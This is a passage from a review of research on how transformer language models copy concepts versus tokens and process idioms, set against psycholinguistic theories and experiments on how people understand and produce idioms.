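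Testing heads one at a time can also miss some of the heads involved. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. Five known induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of this improvement. Other heads in the same group contributed to the rest, although each had almost no effect by itself.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the two routes in a different task. A prompt refers to a technician as "he" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to supply the pronoun for the technician. A model that has linked "technician" with "he" should get this right, while one that repeats the latest pronoun should answer "she". They identified heads for each kind of copying and removed them. The table shows the percentage of correct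 answers before and after removal, on a separate set of 50 prompts for each route.

| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Token heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 94 → 16 | 72 | 80 → 44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 80 → 16 | 41 | 34 → 8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 98 → 70 | 61 | 68 → 64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 98 → 86 | 49 | 80 → 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 88 → 30 | 1 | 46 → 90 |
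| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 100 → 96 | 21 | 48 → 76 |

Removing a small number of concept heads caused a large drop in three models, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing concept heads caused no larger a drop than removing random heads. Token copying seemed to depend on many heads, each with a weak effect.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored higher after losing their token heads, which Trinley and colleagues interpret as a sign that the two routes compete. This interpretation is uncertain because, in their example for this test, the technician's pronoun is also the most recent one, so repeating it would give the right answer. They also use "concept" to mean a link between an occupation and a pronoun, rather than a word made of several tokens. The experiment supports a distinction between copying by meaning and copying by form, but it does not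 necessarily show that the same two sets of heads are responsible.

### Training a model not to copy

Ablation shows what a trained model depends on, but not whether one route needs the other to develop. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that concept heads might develop from token heads.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by training a one-billion-parameter model in a way that did little to reinforce copying. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors on every token. The researchers ignored the errors on any token that completed a two-token sequence found earlier in the same text, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

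After 5,000 training steps, the model repeated random strings with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a model trained normally. A third model, for which the researchers excluded the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%. Having fewer tokens to learn from therefore does not fully explain the first model's poor copying.

The researchers then tested the fully trained models on 34 tasks that require the model's own knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. Each prompt included five examples. The model with little incentive to copy averaged 19.5%, and the normal model averaged 20.6%. Some of the normal model's success came from copying answers that appeared among the examples. When the researchers removed such examples, the model with little incentive to copy averaged 22.1% and the normal model averaged 15.1%. The model that copied less was also better at forming past tenses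 (78.2% against 55.3%) and plurals (76.6% against 63.9%).

The heads of the model with weaker token copying had concept copying scores similar to those of the normal model, which suggests that concept heads can develop without strong token copying. But the model could still copy to some extent, and the researchers did not remove its concept heads to test whether they served the same function. Both models were also poor at translation, the task most closely tied to concept heads, averaging only 6.1% and 4.3%. The main results come from one training run for each kind of model, although a larger pair showed similar trends.

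### Word arithmetic

The two sets of heads can also be used to separate what a model represents about a word's meaning from what it represents about the word's form. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, started from the weights that determine what each head reads and writes. For the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b, they calculated

L = Σ O × V,

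where V is the matrix that extracts information from a vector and O is the matrix that writes the result to the residual stream. Multiplying a word's vector by L, which they call a concept lens, brings out the information that these heads normally copy. Applied to "cardinals", the lens gives results related to sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt.

The researchers tested the lens with analogies. If the vectors capture the relation between a country and its capital, Athens − Greece + China should be closest to Beijing. Accuracy was 80% with the concept lens and 47% with the model's original vectors. A token lens, built the same way from the top token heads, worked better for changes in a word's form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Noun plurals worked with either lens, but verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token lens, perhaps because the ending reflects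 agreement with the subject more than meaning.

Neither lens discards any dimension completely, so the lenses do not divide the model's vectors into two separate parts. When the researchers kept only the 256 most important of the 4,096 dimensions, the results were about the same. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, a lens built from all attention heads did at least as well as the specialized ones. The tests included past tenses, but the researchers did not report regular and irregular verbs separately, so the results do not show whether the model relates "sang" to "sing" the way it relates "walked" to "walk".

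## How people understand idioms

Everyone in the debate over idioms agrees that people store the figurative meaning of a phrase such as "kicked the bucket", whereas the past-tense debate was partly about whether people store regular forms at all. Researchers disagree about how people reach the figurative meaning of an idiom and what happens to the literal meaning in the process. Idioms might have their own memory store and be processed in their own way, or people might understand them using only ordinary vocabulary and some knowledge of familiar phrases.

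### From idiom lists to direct access

Bobrow and Bell proposed in 1973 that people keep a list of idioms apart from their ordinary vocabulary and consult it in a separate mode of processing. On this account, a reader first tries the literal meaning and searches the list only if the literal meaning makes no sense. In their experiment, people read a series of either idiomatic or literal sentences, then a sentence that had both an idiomatic and a literal meaning. The series influenced which meaning they noticed first, which Bobrow and Bell took as evidence of two modes. But a series of idioms could make people expect another one and report it first, without changing how they arrive at either meaning.

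Swinney and Cutler (1979), in *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions*, asked people to decide whether strings of words were acceptable English phrases. People accepted idioms such as "break the ice" sooner than matched phrases such as "break the cup". This suggests that readers don't always try the literal meaning first, since doing so should make idioms slow. The advantage held for several categories of idiom, and it did not depend on how likely each word was to follow the one before or on how aware people were that the materials contained idioms.

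Swinney and Cutler concluded that people store idioms in the ordinary mental lexicon, like long words. From the first word on, a reader both retrieves the phrase and analyzes it literally. Retrieval usually finishes first because it does not require working out how the words fit together.

Idioms do not behave much like long words, however. The past tense of "kick the bucket" is "kicked the bucket", not "kick the bucketed". Some idioms can be made passive or take an extra adjective. People also play with idioms, and Carrol and Segaert (2023) note in *As easy as cake or a piece of pie?* that such creativity is more widespread than researchers sometimes assume. Speakers could do none of this if they could only retrieve each idiom as one unbroken unit.

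Gibbs (1980), in *Spilling the beans on understanding and memory for idioms in conversation*, went further, arguing that people can reach the figurative meaning directly, without interpreting the phrase literally. Students read short stories one line at a time, each ending in an idiom. "He's singing a different tune" might follow a conversation about a singer on the radio, where it is literal. It might instead follow a report about a president who had promised to cut the military budget, where it means that he has changed his mind. The students then judged whether another sentence was a correct paraphrase. Other students saw the idioms without the stories. The table shows how long students took to judge the correct paraphrases, with error percentages in brackets.

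| | Idiomatic meaning | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| With a story | 1,808 ms (5%) | 2,504 ms (8%) |
| Without a story | 1,865 ms (15%) | 2,544 ms (51%) |

The students who read the stories took 3,424 ms for idiomatic uses and 4,328 ms for literal ones, including the time spent reading the idiom. Gibbs suggested that literal uses cause a "double take", in which people first think of the idiomatic meaning, reject it and then arrive at the literal one.

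Two memory experiments supported this idea. In one, people recalled 61% of the literal uses a day after hearing the stories but only 43% of the idiomatic ones, as one would expect if the literal uses had taken extra thought. In the other, people received prompts such as "reveal secret" for "You can let the cat out of the bag". With these prompts, they recalled 57% of the sentences they had heard in a literal context and 54% of those in an idiomatic one. The figurative meaning had apparently occurred to them even when the context was literal.

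These results are strong evidence that readers don't have to reject an idiom's literal meaning before considering another, but weaker evidence that the literal meaning plays no part. People may be slow to understand literal uses of familiar idioms simply because those uses are unexpected. The responses also took seconds, while the literal meaning of a word can become active and fade within a fraction of a second. Tabossi and Cacciari objected that most of the early experiments asked for judgments about sentences, which are too indirect to detect such fast processes.

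### Testing which meaning is active

Cacciari and Tabossi (1988), in *The comprehension of idioms*, used cross-modal priming to test which meanings are active in a listener's mind at a chosen moment. The listener hears a sentence and, at that moment, sees a string of letters and decides whether it is a word. People respond faster to a word if they have just processed something related to it. So a fast response to "death" right after "kicked the bucket" would suggest that the figurative meaning is active, and a fast response to "pail" would suggest that the literal meaning of "bucket" is active.

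In the first experiment, listeners could predict how the idioms would end. They responded faster to words related to the idiom's figurative meaning than to words related to the literal meaning of its last word. The second experiment used idioms that listeners could not recognize until the last word, and they responded faster to the literally related words. The third repeated the second but showed the words 300 ms after the idiom ended. By then, listeners responded faster to both kinds of related word than to unrelated ones.

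None of the earlier accounts explains all three results. If people go directly to the figurative meaning, or begin retrieving the whole phrase at its first word, the figurative meaning should not lag behind the literal meaning in the second experiment. The idiom list can explain this lag, but it can't explain why the figurative meaning was already active as the phrase ended in the first experiment.

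Cacciari and Tabossi instead proposed the configuration hypothesis. People process the words of an idiom like any others and interpret them literally until they have heard enough to recognize a known arrangement, or configuration, of words. The information that identifies the idiom is its "key". The figurative meaning becomes available only when the person recognizes the idiom, at the recognition point. This point comes before the last word in a predictable idiom but at the end of an unpredictable one, so the figurative meaning of an unpredictable idiom takes a moment longer.

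### One idiom, word by word

Suppose someone reads "Ann let the cat out of the bag" with no earlier mention of cats or secrets.

"Ann let" gives no sign of an idiom. The reader retrieves the ordinary verb "let", which could continue in countless ways.

At "the cat," the reader retrieves the noun's ordinary meaning, an animal, and begins to interpret the sentence literally, with Ann allowing a cat to do something. A reader who knows the idiom now has slightly more reason to expect it, but the sentence could just as well say that Ann let the cat sleep.

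"Out" still fits the literal interpretation, since people often let cats out.

After "Ann let the cat out of the", fewer endings are possible. The next word could still be "house", but the words now match a phrase many readers know. If this is the recognition point, the reader retrieves the meaning "revealed the secret" and expects "bag".

"Bag" confirms the idiom. If "car" had appeared instead, the reader could have kept the literal interpretation already under construction.

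Another reader might recognize the idiom at an earlier or later word. A story about a secret could lead readers to recognize it as early as "cat", while a story about a trip to the vet could delay recognition.

To understand "let the cat out of the bag", a reader needs two kinds of stored knowledge. The first is ordinary vocabulary, in which "cat" has a single entry that serves both literal and idiomatic phrases. The second is the knowledge that these words in this order form a familiar phrase with its own meaning, since a reader could not work out from "cat" and "bag" alone that the phrase is about revealing a secret. This knowledge does not require a special list, because people also remember titles, proverbs and lines of poems made of ordinary words. It does not require a separate processing mode either, because the reader processes "let" and "the cat" in the usual way before having any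 reason to suspect an idiom.

### How early recognition comes

Researchers usually estimate an idiom's predictability by leaving out its last word and counting how many people complete it with the idiom. This is practical, but it doesn't identify which word is the key. In *Lexical access during the production of idiomatic phrases*, Sprenger, Levelt and Kempen (2006) criticized the configuration hypothesis for defining the key in a way that doesn't let researchers find it in an arbitrary idiom. They suggested replacing the key with a threshold. Each word adds some activation to the stored idiom, and the person recognizes it once the total is high enough. "Cat" may add more than "the", so how quickly a person recognizes the idiom depends on which words come first.

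Later experiments confirmed that predictability matters, but showed that the delay found in 1988 for unpredictable idioms does not always occur. Tabossi, Fanari and Wolf (2005), in *Spoken Idiom Recognition*, presented idioms in neutral sentences. Halfway through the phrase, only the meanings of predictable idioms were active, as the configuration hypothesis implies. By the end, the meanings of unpredictable idioms were active too, without the extra 300 ms. Length and context may explain part of the difference. In neutral contexts, the figurative meaning is active by the end of long idioms but not short ones. When the context favors the idiom, the figurative meaning is active by the end of short idioms too.

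The same researchers found that recognizing an idiom also affects its literal interpretation. After the beginning of a predictable idiom, such as "let the cat out of the", people were slower to recognize a word that completed the phrase sensibly but literally, such as "house". The figurative meaning remained active even after the literal ending. Unpredictable idioms had no comparable effect. In a reading-time study, *Literal analysis and idiom retrieval in ambiguous idioms processing*, Cacciari and Corradini (2015) likewise found that literal composition and retrieval interacted in a way that depended on when the idiomatic meaning became available.

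### Idioms whose parts have meanings

An idiom's decomposability is how far its figurative meaning can be divided among its words. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to the secret, but the meaning of "kick the bucket" can't be divided this way. The configuration hypothesis, by contrast, treats an idiom's meaning as something people grasp all at once.

In experiments published in 1989, Gibbs and Nayak distinguished three types of idiom. In a normally decomposable idiom, a word relates directly to part of the meaning, as "question" in "pop the question" refers to a marriage proposal. In an abnormally decomposable idiom, the relation is metaphorical, as "maker" in "meet your maker" stands for a deity. In a nondecomposable idiom, such as "kick the bucket", the individual words don't correspond to parts of the meaning. According to their idiom decomposition hypothesis,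 speakers share intuitions about these differences, which determine how far speakers can alter an idiom and keep its meaning. For example, "the question was popped by him" can still refer to a proposal, but "the bucket was kicked by him" has only its literal meaning.

*Speakers' assumptions about the lexical flexibility of idioms* (Gibbs, Nayak and colleagues, 1989) applies the same reasoning to replacing individual words. "John fastened his lips" can still mean that John said nothing, as "John buttoned his lips" does, but "John kicked the pail" no longer means that he died.

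The hypothesis also predicts that people will understand "pop the question" faster than "kick the bucket", because they can use the words of a decomposable idiom to compute its meaning but have to retrieve other idioms whole. Some early experiments did find that people processed decomposable idioms faster.

*Why are idioms recognized fast?* (Tabossi, 2009) reports an experiment that found no such difference. People judged whether phrases were meaningful, and they were faster with decomposable idioms, nondecomposable idioms and clichés (familiar phrases with literal meanings) than with matched control phrases. The advantage was about the same for all three. The obvious explanation is that people know these phrases, whether or not they are figurative. Swinney and Cutler's result may have the same explanation, since people's quick recognition of "break the ice" need not depend on its being an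 idiom. Someone who thinks idioms are stored as long words could reply that clichés are stored that way too, so the result counts most clearly against an effect of decomposability.

People's intuitions about whether idioms are decomposable are less stable than the hypothesis requires. Tabossi, Fanari and Wolf (2008), in *Processing Idiomatic Expressions*, found clear intuitions for only a very small number of idioms, while speakers disagreed about most. *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (Mi, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), which also measures decomposability in language models, reports that an earlier study by Titone and Connine found consistent judgments for fewer than half. It adds that the link between decomposability and grammatical flexibility has proved less robust than researchers first assumed. Judgments about whether "beans" means "secret" in "spill the beans"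 are also hard to interpret, because someone who already knows the idiom can match its parts to its meaning afterwards without ever having used the match to understand it.

### Retrieval and composition together

Titone and Connine proposed a hybrid account in which people retrieve an idiom's meaning directly while also analyzing its words. How much each process contributes depends on how familiar the idiom is. People retrieve the meaning of a very familiar idiom so quickly that it hardly matters whether the words fit that meaning, but words that fit help more when the idiom is unfamiliar. In their account every idiom goes through both processes, whereas the decomposition hypothesis assigns different kinds of idiom to different processes.

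In *The multidetermined nature of idiom processing*, Libben and Titone (2008) collected ratings for 219 English idioms and related them to performance on several tasks. Familiar idioms were easier to understand in every experiment. Decomposability helped only in tasks that asked for an explicit judgment about meaning. The frequency of the idiom's verb mattered for some measures, but whether the verb contributed to the figurative meaning did not.

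Libben and Titone concluded that decomposability plays a limited role in the early stages of comprehension. If people normally built an idiom's meaning from its parts, decomposability should have helped from the start, in all the tasks. Its effect on explicit judgments suggests that people can use the parts when they have a reason to reflect on the phrase. The findings leave it unclear whether familiarity itself or predictability matters more, because Titone and Connine had found that familiar idioms also tend to be predictable. In Cacciari and Tabossi's hypothesis, predictability is central because it determines when a person can recognize the phrase.

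### How speakers produce idioms

Speakers do not have to recognize the idioms they use, because someone who says "hit the road" already knows that it means "leave". Production therefore offers a different way to test whether an idiom has its own entry. Cooper Cutting and Kathryn Bock showed in 1997 that people under pressure to produce one of two idioms sometimes blend them, as in "meet the bucket maker". Blends were more common when the idioms had the same meaning or grammatical structure, so speakers must have access to the structure inside the phrase. People made no more errors with decomposable idioms than with nondecomposable ones.

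Sprenger and colleagues looked for the same combination of whole and parts in error-free speech. They taught 16 Dutch speakers to respond to each name with a phrase. For "Jan", the phrase might be the idiom "viel buiten de boot" (literally "fell outside the boat", meaning "was excluded") or the literal "ging met de boot" ("took the boat"). As the name appeared on the screen, the speakers heard either the noun from the phrase, here "boot", or an unrelated word. The table shows how long they took to start speaking, in milliseconds.

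| | Unrelated word | Noun from the phrase | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal phrase | 890 | 833 | 57 |
| Idiom | 922 | 807 | 115 |

Hearing the noun helped speakers produce both idioms and literal phrases faster, so they must retrieve the noun in an idiom as a separate word. But it saved twice as much time with idioms. Sprenger and colleagues attribute the extra gain to an entry shared by the words of an idiom, which literal phrases lack. Through this entry, "boot" also activates the idiom's other words. The speakers had just memorized the literal phrases, which could have created some link between their words too, so the gap might be wider in ordinary speech.

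In a second experiment, people supplied the last word of idioms such as "Jan viel door de mand" ("Jan fell through the basket", meaning that Jan was exposed). They were faster when they heard "korf", another word for a basket, than when they heard an unrelated word. Baskets have nothing to do with being exposed, so the literal meaning of "mand" must be connected to the word that speakers use in the idiom. The influence also ran the other way in a third experiment, where preparing the last word of an idiom made people faster to name a word with a related literal meaning.

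To explain these results, Sprenger and colleagues proposed the superlemma. A lemma is the entry in memory that holds a word's grammatical properties, and a superlemma is a similar entry for a whole phrase. Someone who wants to say "leave" activates both the lemma "leave" and the superlemma "hit the road", which then compete. The probability of choosing the idiom is

P(superlemma) = activation of the superlemma / total activation of all lemmas and superlemmas.

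Once the speaker selects the superlemma, it activates the ordinary lemmas "hit", "the" and "road". It also limits how the speaker can combine them, for example by ruling out the passive. The speaker then selects each word by the same kind of competition. Because the idiom uses the ordinary word "road", some activation also reaches that word's literal meaning.

The superlemma also holds the grammatical relations between the words. Cutting and Bock's model instead used general phrase patterns with empty slots. Sprenger and colleagues point out that such a pattern cannot by itself ensure that a speaker says "a wolf in sheep's clothing" rather than "a sheep in wolf's clothing".

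### Brain responses before and after recognition

The configuration hypothesis implies that processing changes at the recognition point. Researchers can look for this change in scalp recordings of the brain's electrical response to each word. One component of this response, the N400, is a negative voltage that peaks about 400 ms after a word appears and is smaller for more predictable words.

Vespignani and colleagues, in *Predictive Mechanisms in Idiom Comprehension* (2010), compared brain responses to idioms and literal sentences. Before the recognition point, the words of idioms produced a smaller N400, as predictable words normally do. After it, the difference came largely from another component, a positive voltage called the P300. The researchers concluded that people use two kinds of prediction. Before recognition, they have graded expectations based on probability. Afterwards, they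 check each word against a template in memory.

This is the most direct evidence for a change at the recognition point, but it may not require a second mechanism. Once a reader has recognized "let the cat out of the", the probability of "bag" is close to 1. A response that appears only at very high certainty would look like a switch to template matching.

In *Basic composition and enriched integration in idiom processing*, Canal, Pesciarelli and colleagues (2017) examined whether readers keep combining the literal meanings of an idiom's words after they recognize the idiom. They used changes in gamma-frequency brain activity as a sign of this process and concluded that it does not continue after recognition. In a related conference paper, Canal and colleagues argued that recognizing an idiom interferes with combining the literal meanings, and that readers wait until the end of the idiom to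 fit its meaning into the sentence.

The Dutch experiments, in which the literal meanings of an idiom's words became active, do not necessarily conflict with this, because activating a word's meaning and combining it with others are different steps. A reader might briefly activate the meaning of "bag" without imagining a cat climbing out of one. The Dutch participants also had to produce part of an idiom, not just understand one.

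### Eye movements and second-language readers

Eye-tracking records where people look as they read, so researchers can use it to measure the effort of reading an idiom without asking readers for a judgment. Siyanova-Chanturia, Conklin and Schmitt used it in 2011 to compare the idiom "at the end of the day" with new phrases such as "at the end of the war". Native speakers of English read the idiom faster than the new phrases, whether it meant "eventually" or literally "in the evening". The two uses took them equally long, which fits poorly with Gibbs's double take, under which the literal use should be slower. Non-native speakers read the idioms no faster than the new phrases and took longer over figurative uses than literal ones.

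One explanation is that learners usually know an idiom's words long before they know the idiom. They see "spill" and "beans" separately more often than in the phrase, so the literal meaning comes to mind first. If it does not fit the sentence, they have to go back and look for another meaning.

Santos, Carvalho and Rennó-Costa (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Effort in L2 Idiomatic Processing*, recorded backward eye movements in Brazilian students whose English ranged from beginner to highly proficient. The students read sentences in which a suspect decides to spill the beans about a robbery, or a clumsy chef spills beans over the kitchen floor. More proficient students looked back much less often. This would be expected if readers shift from working out idioms to retrieving them from memory, but proficient readers look back less in any text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would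 need to show that the difference in looking back between figurative and literal sentences shrinks as proficiency grows.

The configuration hypothesis can explain these results without assuming that learners and native speakers use different mechanisms. Under this hypothesis, a reader who barely knows an idiom recognizes it late or not at all, and meanwhile continues to interpret it literally.

### Which accounts have two routes

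All these accounts combine some retrieval with some computation, since a reader still has to fit an idiom into a sentence. A true two-route account makes the stronger claim that a person could understand the same phrase through separable mechanisms. The table compares the accounts on this point and on what they predict about literal meaning.

| Account | Two routes? | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
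| Idiom list | Yes, one after the other | People work it out first and reject it |
| Long words | Yes, in parallel | People work it out alongside retrieval, which usually finishes first |
| Direct access | Not clearly | People can skip it unless the figurative meaning does not fit |
| Decomposition | Yes, by type of idiom | Word meanings help with decomposable idioms only |
| Configuration | No separate idiom route | People build it until they recognize the phrase |
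| Hybrid | Yes, in parallel | It stays available and helps most with unfamiliar idioms |
| Superlemma | No | Word meanings become active even for nondecomposable idioms |

Direct access is hard to classify. In practice it resembles a serial dual-route model in which retrieval comes first, but Gibbs did not propose a separate system for idioms. He argued that the important difference is between conventional and unconventional uses of language, and that this difference is a matter of degree.

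The configuration hypothesis can also be interpreted in more than one way. Libben and Titone group it with the hybrid accounts because it includes both a stored meaning and ordinary processing of the words. But a reader of "let the cat out of the bag" can get the meaning "revealed the secret" only from memory, after reading enough of the words to recognize the phrase. Ordinary processing gives only the literal meaning. The superlemma model is even closer to a single system, because in it, speakers select words and idioms through the same competition.

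The evidence counts most strongly against the idiom list hypothesis, which cannot explain why people understand idioms quickly, and against the idea that people compute decomposable idioms and retrieve the rest. It distinguishes less clearly between the configuration hypothesis and the hybrid accounts, because both predict that people understand familiar idioms quickly and that literal meanings are active early on. They differ most clearly after the recognition point, where a parallel account predicts that composition continues. Canal and colleagues' results suggest that composition is interrupted, but this interpretation depends on gamma activity being a reliable sign of composition.

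## Where language models process idioms

Experiments on people have not settled what happens to an idiom's literal meaning once a reader has recognized the phrase. In a language model, researchers can change the vectors at any layer while the model processes an idiom, then check which meaning the next word fits. The best evidence so far suggests that small models retrieve the figurative meaning in their first few layers and that the literal meaning remains available afterwards. Two earlier studies, one on translation and one on memorized phrases, provided some evidence for this.

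### Idioms in translation models

A translation shows fairly clearly which meaning a model has used, because a word-for-word translation of an idiom is usually wrong. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) studied seven transformers that translate English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian or Spanish. In each, an encoder processes the English sentence and a decoder produces the translation. The researchers used about 37,000 sentences, each labelled as a figurative or literal use of one of 1,482 idioms. They counted a translation as word for word if it contained the literal equivalent of one of the idiom's keywords, usually a noun, and as a paraphrase otherwise.

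The models translated 76% to 82% of the figurative uses word for word, compared with 91% to 95% of the literal uses. The method does not check whether a paraphrase is correct, so some of the paraphrases may also have been bad translations.

When a model paraphrased a figurative idiom, the idiom's tokens attended more to one another and less to the surrounding sentence than in literal uses. The decoder also attended less to the idiom's noun and more to the marker at the end of the English sentence. Dankers and colleagues suggest that the decoder was then using little of the English text and producing the paraphrase more like an ordinary language model. The reduced attention to context is surprising, since only the context shows whether someone who is "at sea" is confused or on a ship.

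To test whether these differences affect the translation, the researchers trained probes to distinguish idioms that a model would paraphrase from those it would translate word for word. They then edited the idioms' vectors to remove the information the probes had used. On average, 27% to 40% of the paraphrases became word-for-word translations, depending on the language. One Dutch translation of "we don't see eye to eye" changed from a phrase meaning "we don't agree" to a meaningless one about eyes. But removing information about how common the idiom's words are had a similar effect on 27% to 34% of the paraphrases. Paraphrasing therefore seems easy to disrupt, and the result does not isolate a mechanism for idioms.

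Newer systems also have trouble with idioms. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4, the best of nine systems, made errors in 28% of cases.

### Predicting the last word

If a model completes "make a mountain out of a" with "molehill", it has almost certainly memorized the phrase, because nothing in the other words suggests a molehill. For *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) collected 814 such English idioms, each at least four words long. They excluded idioms whose last word a model could guess from part of the phrase or from a related word, as it might guess "dogs" from "cats" in "raining cats and dogs". The medium-sized GPT-2 correctly completed 364 of the idioms, which the researchers counted as memorized.

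They then followed each prediction through the layers. A model normally converts its vector into probabilities only after the last layer, but the same step can be applied to the vector h after any layer:

probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(E × h at layer ℓ),

where E contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Predictions of memorized idiom endings developed in two phases. In the large version of GPT-2, the predicted word rose from a rank in the thousands to near the top by about layer 20, but its probability was still below 0.1. In the remaining layers, its probability rose sharply to more than 0.6. For idioms the model had not memorized and for short passages from Wikipedia, the phases were less distinct and the final probability was only about 0.2. The two phases also appeared when GPT-2 correctly completed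 facts, such as an actor's native language.

Haviv and colleagues next set parts of the MLP outputs to zero, in up to three neighboring layers at a time, for 100 memorized idioms. The effect on the predicted word fell steeply over the first ten layers of GPT-2 medium, and changes to the upper layers rarely altered the prediction. They concluded that early layers retrieve the memorized ending and later layers make the model more confident in it.

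However, the experiments removed MLP outputs only for memorized idioms. Zeroing most of the first layer's MLP output changed every prediction, but it might have done the same for ordinary text. A model could also learn to predict "molehill" after "mountain out of a" without connecting the phrase to exaggeration.

### Scoring the two meanings

Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, tested the meanings directly, mainly in Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. They chose 245 idioms that people had rated as having a plausible literal meaning, and put each into a sentence that breaks off shortly after "because", such as

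"He would kick the bucket because he was so".

If the model predicts "old" or "sick" as the next word, it has probably interpreted "kick the bucket" as "die". Predicting "angry" or "mad" suggests that it has interpreted the phrase literally.

The researchers needed a list of such words for each idiom. They had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, write a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). For every possible next token, they took the score that the larger model gave it after the figurative paraphrase and subtracted its score after the literal one. The 20 tokens with the highest results became the figurative list, and the 20 with the lowest became the literal list. For a sentence s, the two scores are

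F(s) = sum of P(token after s) over the figurative list,

L(s) = sum of P(token after s) over the literal list.

A knockout that lowers F and raises L has therefore shifted the model toward the literal meaning.

The lists depend heavily on the paraphrases. For "out in left field", the figurative paraphrase was "completely unrealistic", and the figurative list includes "cartoon", "film" and "romantic", which suit the paraphrase better than the idiom. The scores are also based on one figurative meaning per idiom, although "break the ice" can mean starting a conversation or easing tension.

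### Retrieval in the early layers

Oh and colleagues removed the attention output or the MLP output of one layer at a time, only at the idiom's own tokens, by replacing it with its average over all the idiom sentences. Removing attention had the largest effect at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0), where the figurative score fell by 0.30 and the literal score rose by 0.16. Removing early MLP outputs also lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. From layer 4 on, removing either had little effect.

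They concluded that attention in layers 0 to 3 combines the words of the idiom, and that the MLPs in those layers turn the combination into the figurative meaning. This resembles how models assemble a word from several tokens, a process Busigin and Pinter also traced to layer 1 in a different Llama model.

Unlike the GPT-2 study, this one compared the idioms with other sentences. Removing the MLP output of layer 0 badly damaged the paraphrases too, so that layer is needed for processing words in general. Removing the output of layer 1 damaged the paraphrases significantly less than the idioms. But a paraphrase like "kick the container" is unusual as well as literal. A stricter comparison would use familiar literal phrases, because the early layers might help assemble any well-known phrase. In experiments with people, clichés had the same speed advantage as idioms.

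Oh and colleagues also concluded that the early layers suppress the literal meaning, because removing those layers raised the literal score. This conclusion is less certain because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. When "old" and "sick" become less likely, other words must become more likely, even if nothing was suppressing them.

The researchers then removed attention heads one at a time and selected the 20 whose removal most consistently lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. Fourteen of these "idiomatic heads" are in the first two layers. The researchers next patched the activations of these heads and the early MLPs from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase, to see whether they could produce a figurative meaning. The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average and the literal score fell by 0.29, while patching random components changed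 both by less than 0.01.

The effect varied widely across idioms, with a standard deviation of 0.49 for the figurative score. The random heads were also a weak comparison, because only three of the 20 are in layers 0 to 2, compared with 16 of the idiomatic heads. Patching heads this early may transfer the identity of the word "bucket" as well as the meaning of the idiom, and other early heads might have done the same.

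Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, trained probes on the same model and on Gemma-3-1B, a Google model of similar size, to distinguish idiomatic sentences from conventional ones such as "the dog is outside". In Llama-3.2-1B the probes did best in layers 12 to 16, with 97.5% accuracy. In Gemma they did best at the input, with 85%, and fell to near chance by the last layer. The high accuracy in Llama's late layers does not conflict with early retrieval, because the information can remain in the vectors long after the model has retrieved it. The Gemma result shows that such a probe may measure little more than which words a sentence contains. The probe must have relied on the words at the input, because no token has received any information from the others at that point. The study also used only 40 sentences.

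### Two paths to the next word

In the test sentences, the words "because he was so" follow "kick the bucket", and the model has to continue from there. Attention heads can copy information about the idiom to "because", and later heads can pass it on to the final word, "so". Oh and colleagues call this the intermediate path. The information can also take what they call the direct path, from the idiom's own tokens to "so" without going through "because".

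The researchers first looked for the figurative and literal meanings at each position. They used a separate model to turn every paraphrase into a vector, then checked whether idioms with similar paraphrases also had similar vectors inside Llama. From about layer 4 on, Llama's vectors at "because" matched the figurative paraphrases more closely than the literal ones. At the final word, the literal paraphrases matched about as well as the figurative ones, so the literal meaning must have reached that word somehow.

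The researchers used patching to test the two paths separately. For the intermediate path, they replaced the vector at "because" with the one from a paraphrase and left the idiom's tokens unchanged. For the direct path, they put the paraphrase's vectors at the idiom's tokens but restored the original information at "because", so that any effect had to bypass that word. The table gives the largest change in each score at any layer.

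| Path changed | Paraphrase used | Figurative score | Literal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through "because" | Figurative | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Through "because" | Literal | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Direct | Figurative | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct | Literal | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Replacing the direct path's contents with the figurative paraphrase lowered the literal score by 0.25, while replacing them with the literal paraphrase lowered the figurative score by only 0.10. It is therefore fairly clear that this path carries more of the literal meaning than the figurative.

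The results for "because" are less clear. Oh and colleagues argue that the word mainly carries the figurative meaning, partly because inserting the figurative paraphrase there raised the figurative score without lowering the literal one as much. But the two replacements caused almost equal losses (0.09 and 0.10), which suggests that both meanings pass through "because" in similar amounts. The comparison of vectors is the main evidence that the word favors the figurative meaning.

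Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, the smaller with half a billion parameters, showed the same preferences on both paths. But every sentence used the same template, so "because" was always the first word after the idiom. The path might depend on that position or on the meaning of "because", which introduces a reason. "Direct" is also a loose description, since information on that path could still pass through "he" or "was".

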